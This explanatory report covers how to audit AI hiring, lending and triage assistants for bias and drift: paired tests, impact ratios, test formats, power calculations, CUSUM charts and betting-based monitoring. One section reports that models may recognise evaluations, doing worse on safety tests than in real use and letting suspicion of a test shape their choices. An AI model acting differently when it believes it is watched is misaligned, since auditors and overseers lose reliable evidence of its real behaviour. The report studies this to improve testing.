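A paired test detects bias only in the decision it tests. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, résumés that were identical except for names or pronouns. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to be hired, but most of the models recommended lower pay for women. An employer that tested only the hiring decision would have missed the pay gap.

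### When the measures disagree

The employer's impact ratio of 0.77 could be right even if a paired test of its assistant correctly found no gap. This would happen if the assistant advanced half of the applicants who hold a forklift licence and none of the others. If 600 of the 1,000 people in group A have the licence, 300 (30%) advance. If 92 of the 200 in group B have it, 46 (23%) advance. A paired test would find no gap because changing the name on a résumé doesn't change whether the applicant has a licence.

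The impact ratio shows that group B does worse, but it does not show why. The paired test shows that the assistant barely reacts to these names, if it reacts at all. Several explanations for the lower rate remain:

- **The job requires the licence.** The difference then comes from who holds one, which may reflect unequal access to training.
- **The job does not require it.** The assistant is then shutting out capable people, and more of them in group B. The employer can check by comparing how well workers with and without a licence do the job.
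- **The assistant reacts to something else linked to group membership**, such as a college, a postcode or a gap in employment. The tester can change those details in a further paired test.
- **The gap arose by chance.** This is quite possible with only 200 people in group B, and more months of data would help to settle it.

An assistant can also meet the four-fifths threshold while treating identical résumés differently. In the test with 5,000 pairs, it did so with an impact ratio of 0.292 / 0.30, or 0.97, far above the threshold. An effect that small might be acceptable in low-stakes use, but an employer with a million applicants would wrongly turn away thousands of people if the same gap held for them. A good ratio can also hide a larger effect. If group B's applicants were better qualified on average, they might advance as often as group A's even though the assistant marked each of them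 down.

### Working without demographic data

Calculating an impact ratio requires knowing each applicant's group, and deployers often don't record race, sex or disability. In the United States, some official reasons to ask for this information are disappearing. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers are supposed to keep records by race and sex. But the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring employers' regular workforce reports, and its commissioners voted 2–1 in December to end the data collection, as Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. Those reports cover workers, so they don't show how many applicants a screening tool rejects, but employers that no longer file them may stop asking about race and sex. Federal contractors also had to stop using a standard form for disclosing disabilities by 21 September 2026, according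 to DLA Piper's *US federal*.

One workaround is to guess each person's group from a proxy, such as a surname or address, but the guesses are often wrong. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* used four surnames to signal that an applicant was Black. Depending on the surname, 54% to 90% of people who have it report being Black. Such mistakes usually make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Suppose the employer's proxy puts 200 applicants in group B, but 60 of them belong to group A, while 60 members of B are counted in A. If the mistakes are unrelated to who advances, the employer will measure rates of about 29.6% and 25.1%. The ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.85, and the assistant appears to pass. If the mistakes are related to who advances, the measured gap can be too small or too large.

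Asking people to volunteer the information gives more accurate labels, but the people who answer may not be typical. If half of the 200 applicants in group B reply, and 27 of those 100 advanced compared with 19 of the 100 who didn't reply, the measured rate for B will be 27% instead of 23%. Such an overestimate is especially likely if the employer asks after announcing its decisions, because rejected applicants have less reason to reply.

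Synthetic cases avoid the need for personal data, because the tester decides what each case reveals, and they can also supply ground truth. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from 186 real job descriptions. For each, they had a language model write a résumé that met the requirements, then made stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications and weaker ones by removing required ones. They also made equally qualified pairs by rewording a résumé and adding different signs of race and gender.

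Nine models from 2024 and 2025 then compared the résumés two at a time. When one candidate was stronger, any answer except that candidate was an error, so the team could compare error rates by group. When the candidates were equally qualified, a model should have declined to choose or, if forced to, picked each group about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 96% of unequal pairs, but some models favoured Black candidates and women among equally qualified applicants for jobs such as software engineer.

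The main weakness of synthetic cases is that they are simpler than real ones. Few real candidates have all of a rival's qualifications plus one more, and a synthetic test doesn't measure which people actually apply. It can show how an assistant responds to the details the tester thought to change, but not how many people the assistant has harmed.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But individual complaints are weak evidence about unequal treatment, because a rejected applicant rarely sees how the assistant treated anyone else. People who never learn that an assistant screened them cannot complain about it.

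A crowd-sourced audit shows outsiders comparisons that individual users don't see. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 American adults pairs of cases in which GPT-5.4's characters behaved differently by race, gender or politics, and asked which case more urgently needed review. People who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Combining all 8,010 choices still produced a partial ranking, with 36 of the 306 cases clearly more urgent than average and 34 clearly less urgent.

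That ranking reflects the crowd's own stereotypes. In one case, every non-binary character made a name tag by hand instead of taking a printed one. The case ranked 276th, and one participant called the behaviour "believable". Other participants objected to cases because the behaviour contradicted a stereotype, such as one in which men called their children's caregivers more often than women did. A crowd can therefore suggest what to investigate, but its lack of concern is poor evidence that an assistant is fair.

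Readers also cannot use the collection to estimate how common bias is, because the team searched for cases with gaps and rewrote, up to three times, any scenario that did not produce one.

### Which measure should govern

In the United States, the dispute is mainly about whether employers should be liable for unequal outcomes or only for unequal treatment. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the second view in its June 2026 opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Title VII is the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a practice has a "disparate impact" when it looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another. The office argues that such a disparity should matter only when it strongly suggests intentional discrimination.

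The opinion is mainly concerned with how employers respond to pressure over outcomes. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit may start making decisions by race to improve its figures. The opinion cites New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, denying promotions to people who had earned them. Raghavan and Kim, who do not share the opinion's conclusions, raise a related concern about software. If developers train a tool to satisfy the four-fifths rule, they may get an acceptable ratio without learning why the groups differed or whether the tool picks good workers.

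The case for looking at outcomes is that a practice can treat everyone alike and still exclude people for no good reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma or a pass on an intelligence test. Lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the requirements excluded more Black applicants and had no significant link to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company. A paired test would not have detected the problem, because a Black and a white applicant with the same schooling and test score would have got the same result.

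In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows applies this reasoning to AI. She argues that an automated screen can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Evidence of intent is hard to find in such a system, but its results can be measured. Other former agency leaders reject the Justice Department's reading of the law. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they say that the Supreme Court has long enforced the bans on unequal treatment and disparate impact together, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence that no other justice joined.

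In the forklift example, the 1978 guidelines would require an employer whose licence rule had an adverse impact to show that the rule helped to identify people who could do the job. The Justice Department would presume that the rule is job-related and object only if it had no plausible connection to the work. The two approaches differ more in who has to explain a gap, and how good the explanation must be, than in the statistics.

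Equal error rates might look like a compromise, since they take qualifications into account. But they usually conflict with equal outcomes. Suppose 50% of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's are qualified, and the assistant advances 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who advance | 40% of all applicants | 24% of all applicants |
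| Unqualified applicants who advance | 5% of all applicants | 7% of all applicants |
| Total who advance | 45% | 31% |
| Share of those advancing who are qualified | 89% | 77% |

The error rates are the same for both groups, but the impact ratio is 0.69. Candidates advanced from group B are also less likely to be qualified than those advanced from group A. Changing the cutoff for one group could equalise the number of candidates advanced from each group, but the error rates would then differ, and the assistant would treat people differently by group.

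Calculating these figures also requires knowing who is qualified. Employers usually judge that from past hiring decisions or managers' ratings, which may themselves be biased. Equal error rates are easier to defend as the main measure in triage, where a later examination can often show who needed urgent care.

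## How the design of a bias test shapes its result

A tester can ask the assistant to score each applicant, to say yes or no to each, or to rank several side by side. A gap between groups that appears in only one of these formats may be weak evidence of how the assistant behaves in general, but it still matters to a deployer that uses that format.

Earlier audits of language models contradict one another. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight that looked for bias involving women and ethnic minorities. Two found that models favoured these groups, four found that models disadvantaged them, and two had mixed results. One of the mixed studies, like Gerszberg and colleagues, found that models favoured women in hiring but not in pay. In that study, the models compared several candidates for the hiring question but considered them one at a time for the salary question.

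### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk tested whether a test's format could produce such contradictions. Fourteen models read short appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, under names that signalled race and gender. The models scored single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several appeals.

When models scored one appeal at a time, Black claimants received 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. In the rankings, Asian claimants finished 0.067 positions behind white claimants, or one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants finished 0.044 positions behind, but the confidence interval just includes zero, and there was no clear gap for Black claimants. The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, and all these gaps are small. The reason someone needed help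 mattered far more, as models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause than to people who had brought it on themselves.

The money task also showed that an obvious test can understate bias. When the appeals differed only in the names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount, and the average racial gap was $36. Lukk then disguised the test by giving the claimants different circumstances, and rotated the names so that those differences would cancel out over many prompts. The average gap rose to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, and random variation enlarges such an average once models stop splitting the money equally.

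### The same formats in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They used 12 invented applications each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, and submitted each one under 40 different names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. In the disguised rankings, the four applications differed in quality, and each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position in the list.

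The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men) in three domains and three formats. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of 36 would look significant by chance. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which demands stronger evidence when there are many comparisons, and none of the 36 gaps survived it. These are some of the results for Black applicants compared with white ones, where a positive figure favours Black applicants:

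| Task | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to +0.021 |
| Hiring, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Hiring, ranking (with later data) | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

A gap that fails the correction may still be real. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in lending only about once in 400 tests, and the gap in hiring ratings is in the same direction. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that their data fit a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants in ratings, about half the size Lukk found. They found no sign of a penalty in rankings.

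Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 positions, or about one place in every nine rankings. That is roughly twice the largest demographic gap in the rankings, although the data are too noisy to show that the order effect is larger. If a tester always listed the white-named candidate first, order alone could create an apparent racial penalty bigger than Lukk's.

Rotating the order removes this distortion from a test but not from real use. If an employer's software lists applicants in order of arrival, early applicants may get a small advantage unrelated to merit.

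### What the null result rules out

A test may find no gap because it is too weak to detect one. To check their analysis, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps of known size in the triage rankings:

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

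The analysis clearly detected the two larger gaps but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. It could miss a gap the size of Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067.

The researchers also ran equivalence tests. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap, and weak data will usually fail to reject that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes the gap is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and the data have to rule this out. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval must fall inside the margin. They used Lukk's published effects as margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

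The hiring ratings passed narrowly, with an interval that reached 0.084. The hiring rankings failed at first, because the standard error was 0.090 positions and the interval reached 0.174. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected five times as many rankings in total, which cut the standard error to 0.027. The new interval reached 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027, or about 0.052, which is inside the margin. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result.

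This limit on the ranking gap applies only to hiring. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a ranking gap, the gap would have to be at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. A penalty as large as Lukk's could exist in either domain.

Even in hiring, the limit applies to Black applicants, whereas Lukk's clearest ranking penalty was for Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's figure for Asian claimants as their margin because it was the largest Lukk reported for rankings, but they give no matching limit for Asian applicants. Their result makes a general ranking penalty less likely but does not refute Lukk's finding about Asian claimants.

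### Why the studies disagree

Other material in the prompt can change the measured gap. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small downloadable models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate, from 1 to 10. Some adverts used assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive", while others used cooperative ones such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85 with the assertive adverts, compared with 7.53 for women and 7.11 for men with the cooperative ones. An auditor who used only one kind of advert would therefore find women either slightly behind men or ahead of them, depending on the wording.

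For race, the researchers compared adverts that welcomed under-represented candidates with adverts that stressed "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities:

| Advert | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive wording | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| "Cultural fit" wording | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |

On average, non-white candidates lost an advantage over white candidates but did not drop below them, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger falls in non-white candidates' scores as a penalty. One model, Mistral, did score non-white candidates 1.27 points lower than white candidates when the advert stressed cultural fit.

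These gaps are many times larger than those in the other two studies. The prompts stated the candidate's race or gender outright and said that no other background was available, so the models had little other information to use. Vohra and Ravikiran's models were given a full application and had to infer race from a name. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that their sparse profiles and explicit labels probably enlarged the effects. Their models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, are also far smaller than most commercial ones.

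The difference between the aid and hiring results is harder to explain. Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's appeals on their own five models and found gaps in the same directions, but both confidence intervals included zero. This hints that something about the aid appeals matters. Allowing ties may matter too, because a model that must strictly rank equal candidates has to choose on some irrelevant basis. Reasoning settings may also play a role. In an exploratory check, the rating advantage for Black applicants in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009 when the researchers let two models reason before answering.

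Some apparent effects of wording come from mistakes in the test's design. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants at first seemed to score 0.32 points lower under one version. But their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones with white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points.

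The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that group membership matters more when a model has little other information, and that the surrounding text can shift the effect in either direction. None of the three studies tested this directly by adding detail to the same applications and changing nothing else.

### Whether models recognise a test

Developers train models to avoid obvious discrimination, so a model that recognises a bias test may answer more carefully than it would in real use. To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. They asked once with a list of possible answers that included a fairness test, and once without a list.

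| Applications in the request | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness or bias test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different, with names from different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The requests in the last row contained no racial comparison, so the 74% of answers that chose "fairness test" were wrong. Offering that answer evidently prompted models to pick it. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the unprompted figure as a minimum and the multiple-choice figure as a maximum. In both methods, the model answers questions about a request after deciding how to respond to it, so the results cannot show whether any suspicion affected the original decision.

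Lukk suggests that models split the money equally because they noticed the audit. As evidence, models almost never split it equally when claimants differed only in the cause of their need, but a model might reasonably treat the cause as relevant. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, including those that differed only in a hobby. The models may have been treating like cases alike. But they also took the hobby comparisons for fairness tests, so the experiment cannot show whether they tied the applications for that reason or because they noticed they were being tested.

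Information about what a test is for may affect a model's behaviour more than information that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models at OpenAI handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but stating the test's aim changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect statements moved the rate in opposite directions. These were not bias tests, but the result suggests caution about placing identical résumés side by side under different names, because that makes the test's aim easy to infer.

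Developers have also begun to measure whether a model internally recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools found signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The post complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, which a tester would need to know to correct the results.

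Testers may also find it harder to get such evidence from outside the model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening. The report is about agents in general, but a bias tester who reads a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion relies on one of the same sources of evidence.

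### The developer interface and the product

Most audits send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) explains that this makes large experiments easier and cheaper, but that chatbot users see a different interface. The chat product adds layers around the model.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chat interface, within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and answers were more consistent from run to run. On BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social stereotypes, 93.3% of the API answers were right, compared with 91.1% of the chat answers.

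Testing through the API rather than the chat product could also change which model looked better. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat product (90.8% to 93.9%). A buyer who relied on the API scores would have picked the model that did worse in the product.

Adding publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions to the API requests barely changed the average accuracy gap between the API and the products, and changing the randomness settings did not significantly affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the products used exactly the same model version, so some of the gap may come from differences between models. Whatever the cause, the API score does not measure the accuracy of the product a deployer would use.

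Testing the product directly is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, Vohra and Ravikiran's 40,726 requests would take 34 days of continuous testing. Providers' terms of service may also forbid automated use of the chat product. An outside auditor can sometimes build a copy of the assistant through the API instead. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) advises against relying on a copy unless the auditor knows the underlying model and the system prompt. The auditor should also compare the copy's answers with the real assistant's, and not use the copy to judge behaviour that separate filters control.

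### What a defensible test needs

If an employer's assistant ranks applicants ten at a time, the main bias test should also use rankings of ten, with the employer's own instructions, adverts and software. Having the assistant also rate applicants and make yes-or-no decisions would show whether a gap between groups is specific to ranking. The tester should rotate the order of applicants and check that each group's names appear on equally strong applications.

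The tester should also introduce a gap of known size between groups and confirm that the analysis finds it. Adding the gap to the results checks only the statistical analysis. To check the whole process, the tester can run a copy of the assistant with an added instruction to favour one group.

Finally, the report of a null result should state the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect. In the earlier example of a paired test with 5,000 résumés, 4% of pairs received different decisions. At that rate, a test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.8 percentage points. A test with 500 résumés has the same chance of detecting a gap of about 2.5 points. The smaller test could still reveal serious discrimination, but an employer could not cite a null result from it as evidence that no bias exists.

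A small employer or clinic may be unable to run a sound audit, but probably more for lack of expertise than because of the number of requests. Vohra and Ravikiran's core design needed 1,998 requests per model in each domain, and most of the answers were one to four numbers. Designing a fair test is harder, and even these researchers initially gave different groups applications of different quality.

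A software supplier could spread that cost by running the large test once for all its customers. But the supplier benefits from a good result, and its test would not cover each customer's adverts and instructions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend testing every job advert before publication, which would be a heavy burden for a small firm. A less demanding compromise is for the supplier to publish its full test, including the smallest gap it can detect, and for each customer to run a few hundred paired cases through its own setup. The customers' tests would still miss small gaps, including any caused by their own adverts.

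## Telling a real change from chance in repeated tests

Suppose a deployer tests an assistant in March and September, and the error rate rises from 2% to 3%. The September sample may have contained more errors by chance. If the change is real, the deployer still has to find the cause, because the assistant itself may not have changed.

### Where drift comes from

Drift is a lasting change in an assistant's results. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists model updates, a different mix of users and changes to the documents that an assistant searches among its causes. A change in the graders can look like drift even when the assistant's answers are as good as before.

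A new model can cause errors because the system's settings were chosen for the old one. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a system that shortlists possible answers and is meant to leave out the right one no more than 10% of the time. When the researchers swapped in a smaller model and kept the old model's calibration, the miss rate rose to 16.4%. Recalibrating on fresh data from the new model kept the rate at 9.9%. A deployer who saw only the higher figure might wrongly conclude that the new model was unusable.

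New users can raise the error rate of an assistant that has not changed at all. Suppose a hospital's assistant is wrong in 1% of routine cases and 6% of complex ones, and sicker patients begin to use it:

| | Error rate | Share of cases in March | Share of cases in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 80% | 60% |
| Complex | 6% | 20% | 40% |
| All cases | | 2% wrong | 3% wrong |

Applying the March shares to the September error rates gives 2% again, so the assistant has not become worse at either kind of case. But more patients are getting wrong answers, and the hospital may decide to send complex cases straight to a clinician.

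Correct answers can also change. If a medical body lowers the recommended dose of a drug in July, an assistant that still gives the old dose is now wrong. Rerunning the March test with the March answer key would not reveal the error, so someone has to update the key. Outcome data can have the opposite problem and suggest an error where there was none. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses tools whose warnings lead clinicians to intervene. If the treatment works, the predicted illness never appears, and a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

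Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much a new version of a model judge can shift scores. Twelve models graded school essays in Portuguese and English, which allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer model. Scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that changed its judge between two year groups could have recorded a 133-point fall in scores even if both groups wrote equally well.

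Even an unchanged judge can become less reliable. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge may agree well with people on one set of cases but less well once users start asking about something else.

### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as making many comparisons in one audit does. If nothing has changed, 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of producing at least one false alarm in a year, and will produce 2.6 on average. Testing five groups separately each week would raise that average to 13.

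Repeatedly testing overlapping data also causes false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined the common practice of monitoring a model judge by rerunning a significance test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing changed.

One fix is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 52 tests, each would use a level of about 0.1%, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. But each test then needs more than twice as many graded answers to detect the same change. This method also tests each week separately, so it doesn't combine the evidence from ten slightly bad weeks in a row.

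### Adding up small deviations

The British statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, for factory inspection. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far results exceed their normal level. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the formula:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's result − normal level − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up in the running total. The best allowance is half the change the deployer wants to detect, according to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long run of good results from hiding a later deterioration.

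Suppose experts grade 400 random answers a week. At the normal error rate of 2%, they find eight errors on average, and the deployer wants to detect a rise to 3%, or 12 errors. The allowance is half the difference, or two, so each week adds the number of errors minus ten. The deployer sets the alarm to go off when the total exceeds ten. In this run, the true error rate rises to 3% at the start of week 5:

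| Week | Errors | Errors minus 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 13 | +3 | 5 |
| 7 | 11 | +1 | 6 |
| 8 | 14 | +4 | 10 |
| 9 | 12 | +2 | 12 (alarm) |

The alarm came from five moderately bad weeks combined, none of which would have failed an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. Even a count of 14 or more errors in a week would occur about 3% of the time at the normal rate, and the test flags a high count only if its probability is 2.5% or less.

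*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a CUSUM to track the share of cancers that an AI caught over 200 simulated batches of 1,000 cases. The signal fell and recovered once, then fell again after batch 100 and did not recover. The researchers also changed the mix of patients to see which groups lowered the overall share. A CUSUM alone cannot distinguish a change in the AI's performance from a change in the patient mix, so the hospital in the earlier example would need one chart for routine cases and another for complex ones.

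### Betting against a fair system

A CUSUM left running long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Another family of tests limits the chance of ever raising one, however often someone looks at the results. These tests use e-values, which are measures of evidence that average no more than 1 when nothing is wrong.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain the idea as a game. An auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that a system favours one group. Take the employer's assistant that advances 30% of group A's applicants and 23% of group B's. The auditor looks at one random applicant from each group at a time and follows these steps:

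1. Before seeing the two decisions, the auditor stakes a fraction of the current money on A doing better, say 20%.
2. If only the applicant from A advances, the money grows by 20%. If only the applicant from B advances, it shrinks by 20%. If both get the same decision, it stays the same.
3. The auditor carries the money over to the next pair and can change the size or direction of the bet, using only past results.
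4. If the money ever reaches $20, the auditor concludes that the rates differ.

After two wins, a loss and another win, the auditor's $1 has become $1 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 1.2 = $1.38. If the assistant advances both groups at the same rate, no betting strategy can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most 5%. The auditor can check after every pair, stop early or extend the audit without raising that limit.

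With true rates of 30% and 23%, an auditor who always bets 20% needs about 480 pairs to reach $20. Real auditors don't know the best bet in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a rule that estimates it from earlier results. The rule also keeps bets very small when those results show no gap, because an auditor who kept betting 20% on a fair system would gradually lose the money needed to detect a later problem.

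An auditor who wants to ignore small gaps can subtract a tolerance from each result. Since either group might be ahead, the auditor splits the money between two bets, one in each direction. Chugg and colleagues also tested their method on census data, switching from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The method kept false alarms within the chosen limit. A standard test repeated without correction exceeded that limit, and a corrected version took longer to detect the change.

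Small violations remain hard to prove. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) used a related method to audit models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The audits allowed a gap of 5 percentage points between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. They needed about 200 decisions on average when the true gap was 17 points, but more than 2,300 when it was 9 points, and at least a quarter of the audits with the 9-point gap still reached no verdict.

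The hardest comparison covered only people who actually earned more than $50,000. One model's gap was 7.5 points, and 80% of audits were inconclusive even though as many as 3,362 cases were available. None of the audits wrongly cleared a model that broke the limit, but a regulator who read "inconclusive" as a pass would clear many unfair models.

### Checking the judge as well as the assistant

Li uses two betting tests to find out whether the assistant or its model judge has changed. The first tracks the assistant's scores, and the second tracks a set of anchors, which are old answers that people have already graded and that the judge regrades at regular intervals. The anchors and their human grades never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades must come from the judge. If both tests raise an alarm within a set time of each other, Li's rule is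 to attribute the change to the judge, because a changed judge also makes the assistant's scores unreliable.

In one experiment, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs, and the rule never attributed it to the assistant. A method closely related to CUSUM, tuned to avoid false alarms, detected the same change only 8% of the time. This is one setting, but it suggests that the betting approach can provide its stronger guarantee without detecting changes more slowly.

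Small anchor sets can work. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, though detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. When a judge has changed, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the scores if they have all moved together, regrading the old answers if their ranking has changed, and withholding the new judge if its scores no longer separate good answers from bad.

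If the judge is unchanged but grades a new type of question badly, its grades on the fixed anchors will stay the same, and Li's method may wrongly attribute the change in scores to the assistant. Only fresh expert grades on recent conversations protect against this.

### How many graded answers a comparison needs

Before collecting data, a deployer can calculate how many answers it must grade to have an 80% chance of detecting a given change, a probability known as the test's power. The figures below assume a two-sided test at the 5% level and an error rate that starts at 2%:

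| Rise in error rate | Graded answers in each period | Conversations needed if the group makes up 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 76,000 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 | 23,000 |
| 2% to 6% | 380 | 7,500 |

The last column is larger because only one conversation in 20 comes from the group. Experts still grade only the group's answers, if the deployer can identify them.

Half of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the earlier period. If the deployer already knew the old error rate precisely, about 1,750 new answers would be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. It is therefore useful to grade a large sample once, soon after deployment, and compare later periods with it. This also helps to catch slow drift, because an error rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points a month will rarely look different from the month before but will be 1.2 points above the baseline after a year.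 *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes comparing results either with the previous period or with the original baseline.

### Small groups and small deployers

A clinic with 500 conversations a month would need nearly eight months to collect 3,800 graded answers, even if it graded every conversation. By then a rise from 2% to 3% would have caused about 38 extra wrong answers. Such a clinic can realistically detect only large changes with its own data.

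A clinic can combine several months of results, but this delays the result and makes recent changes look smaller. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3% in the last month of a quarter, the quarterly figure is only 2.3%. A software supplier could instead combine data from 20 similar clinics, giving it 10,000 conversations a month. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes combining tasks that use the same skill. A hospital might pool its results for visit notes, summaries of hospital stays and discharge instructions, since all three require the model to summarise.

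Pooling results can hide a problem that affects only a small group. Li simulated a mild fall in quality on one topic. A monitor that combined all topics never detected it, even when a stronger judge regraded 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of regrading.

Separate monitors need a stricter threshold to keep false alarms under control. An auditor who uses betting tests to watch ten groups can require $200 instead of $20 for each. If the bets grow at a steady rate, reaching $200 takes only about 1.8 times as many pairs as reaching $20.

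Synthetic cases reduce the wait for enough data on rare groups, because testers can write as many as they need and run the same ones before and after a change. If a new version gets 1.5% of the cases newly wrong and 0.5% newly right, the error rate rises by one percentage point. Running about 1,600 cases on both versions would give an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Testers can reduce the number of cases needed by choosing informative ones. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) does this by concentrating on the inputs that matter most to the fairness measure.

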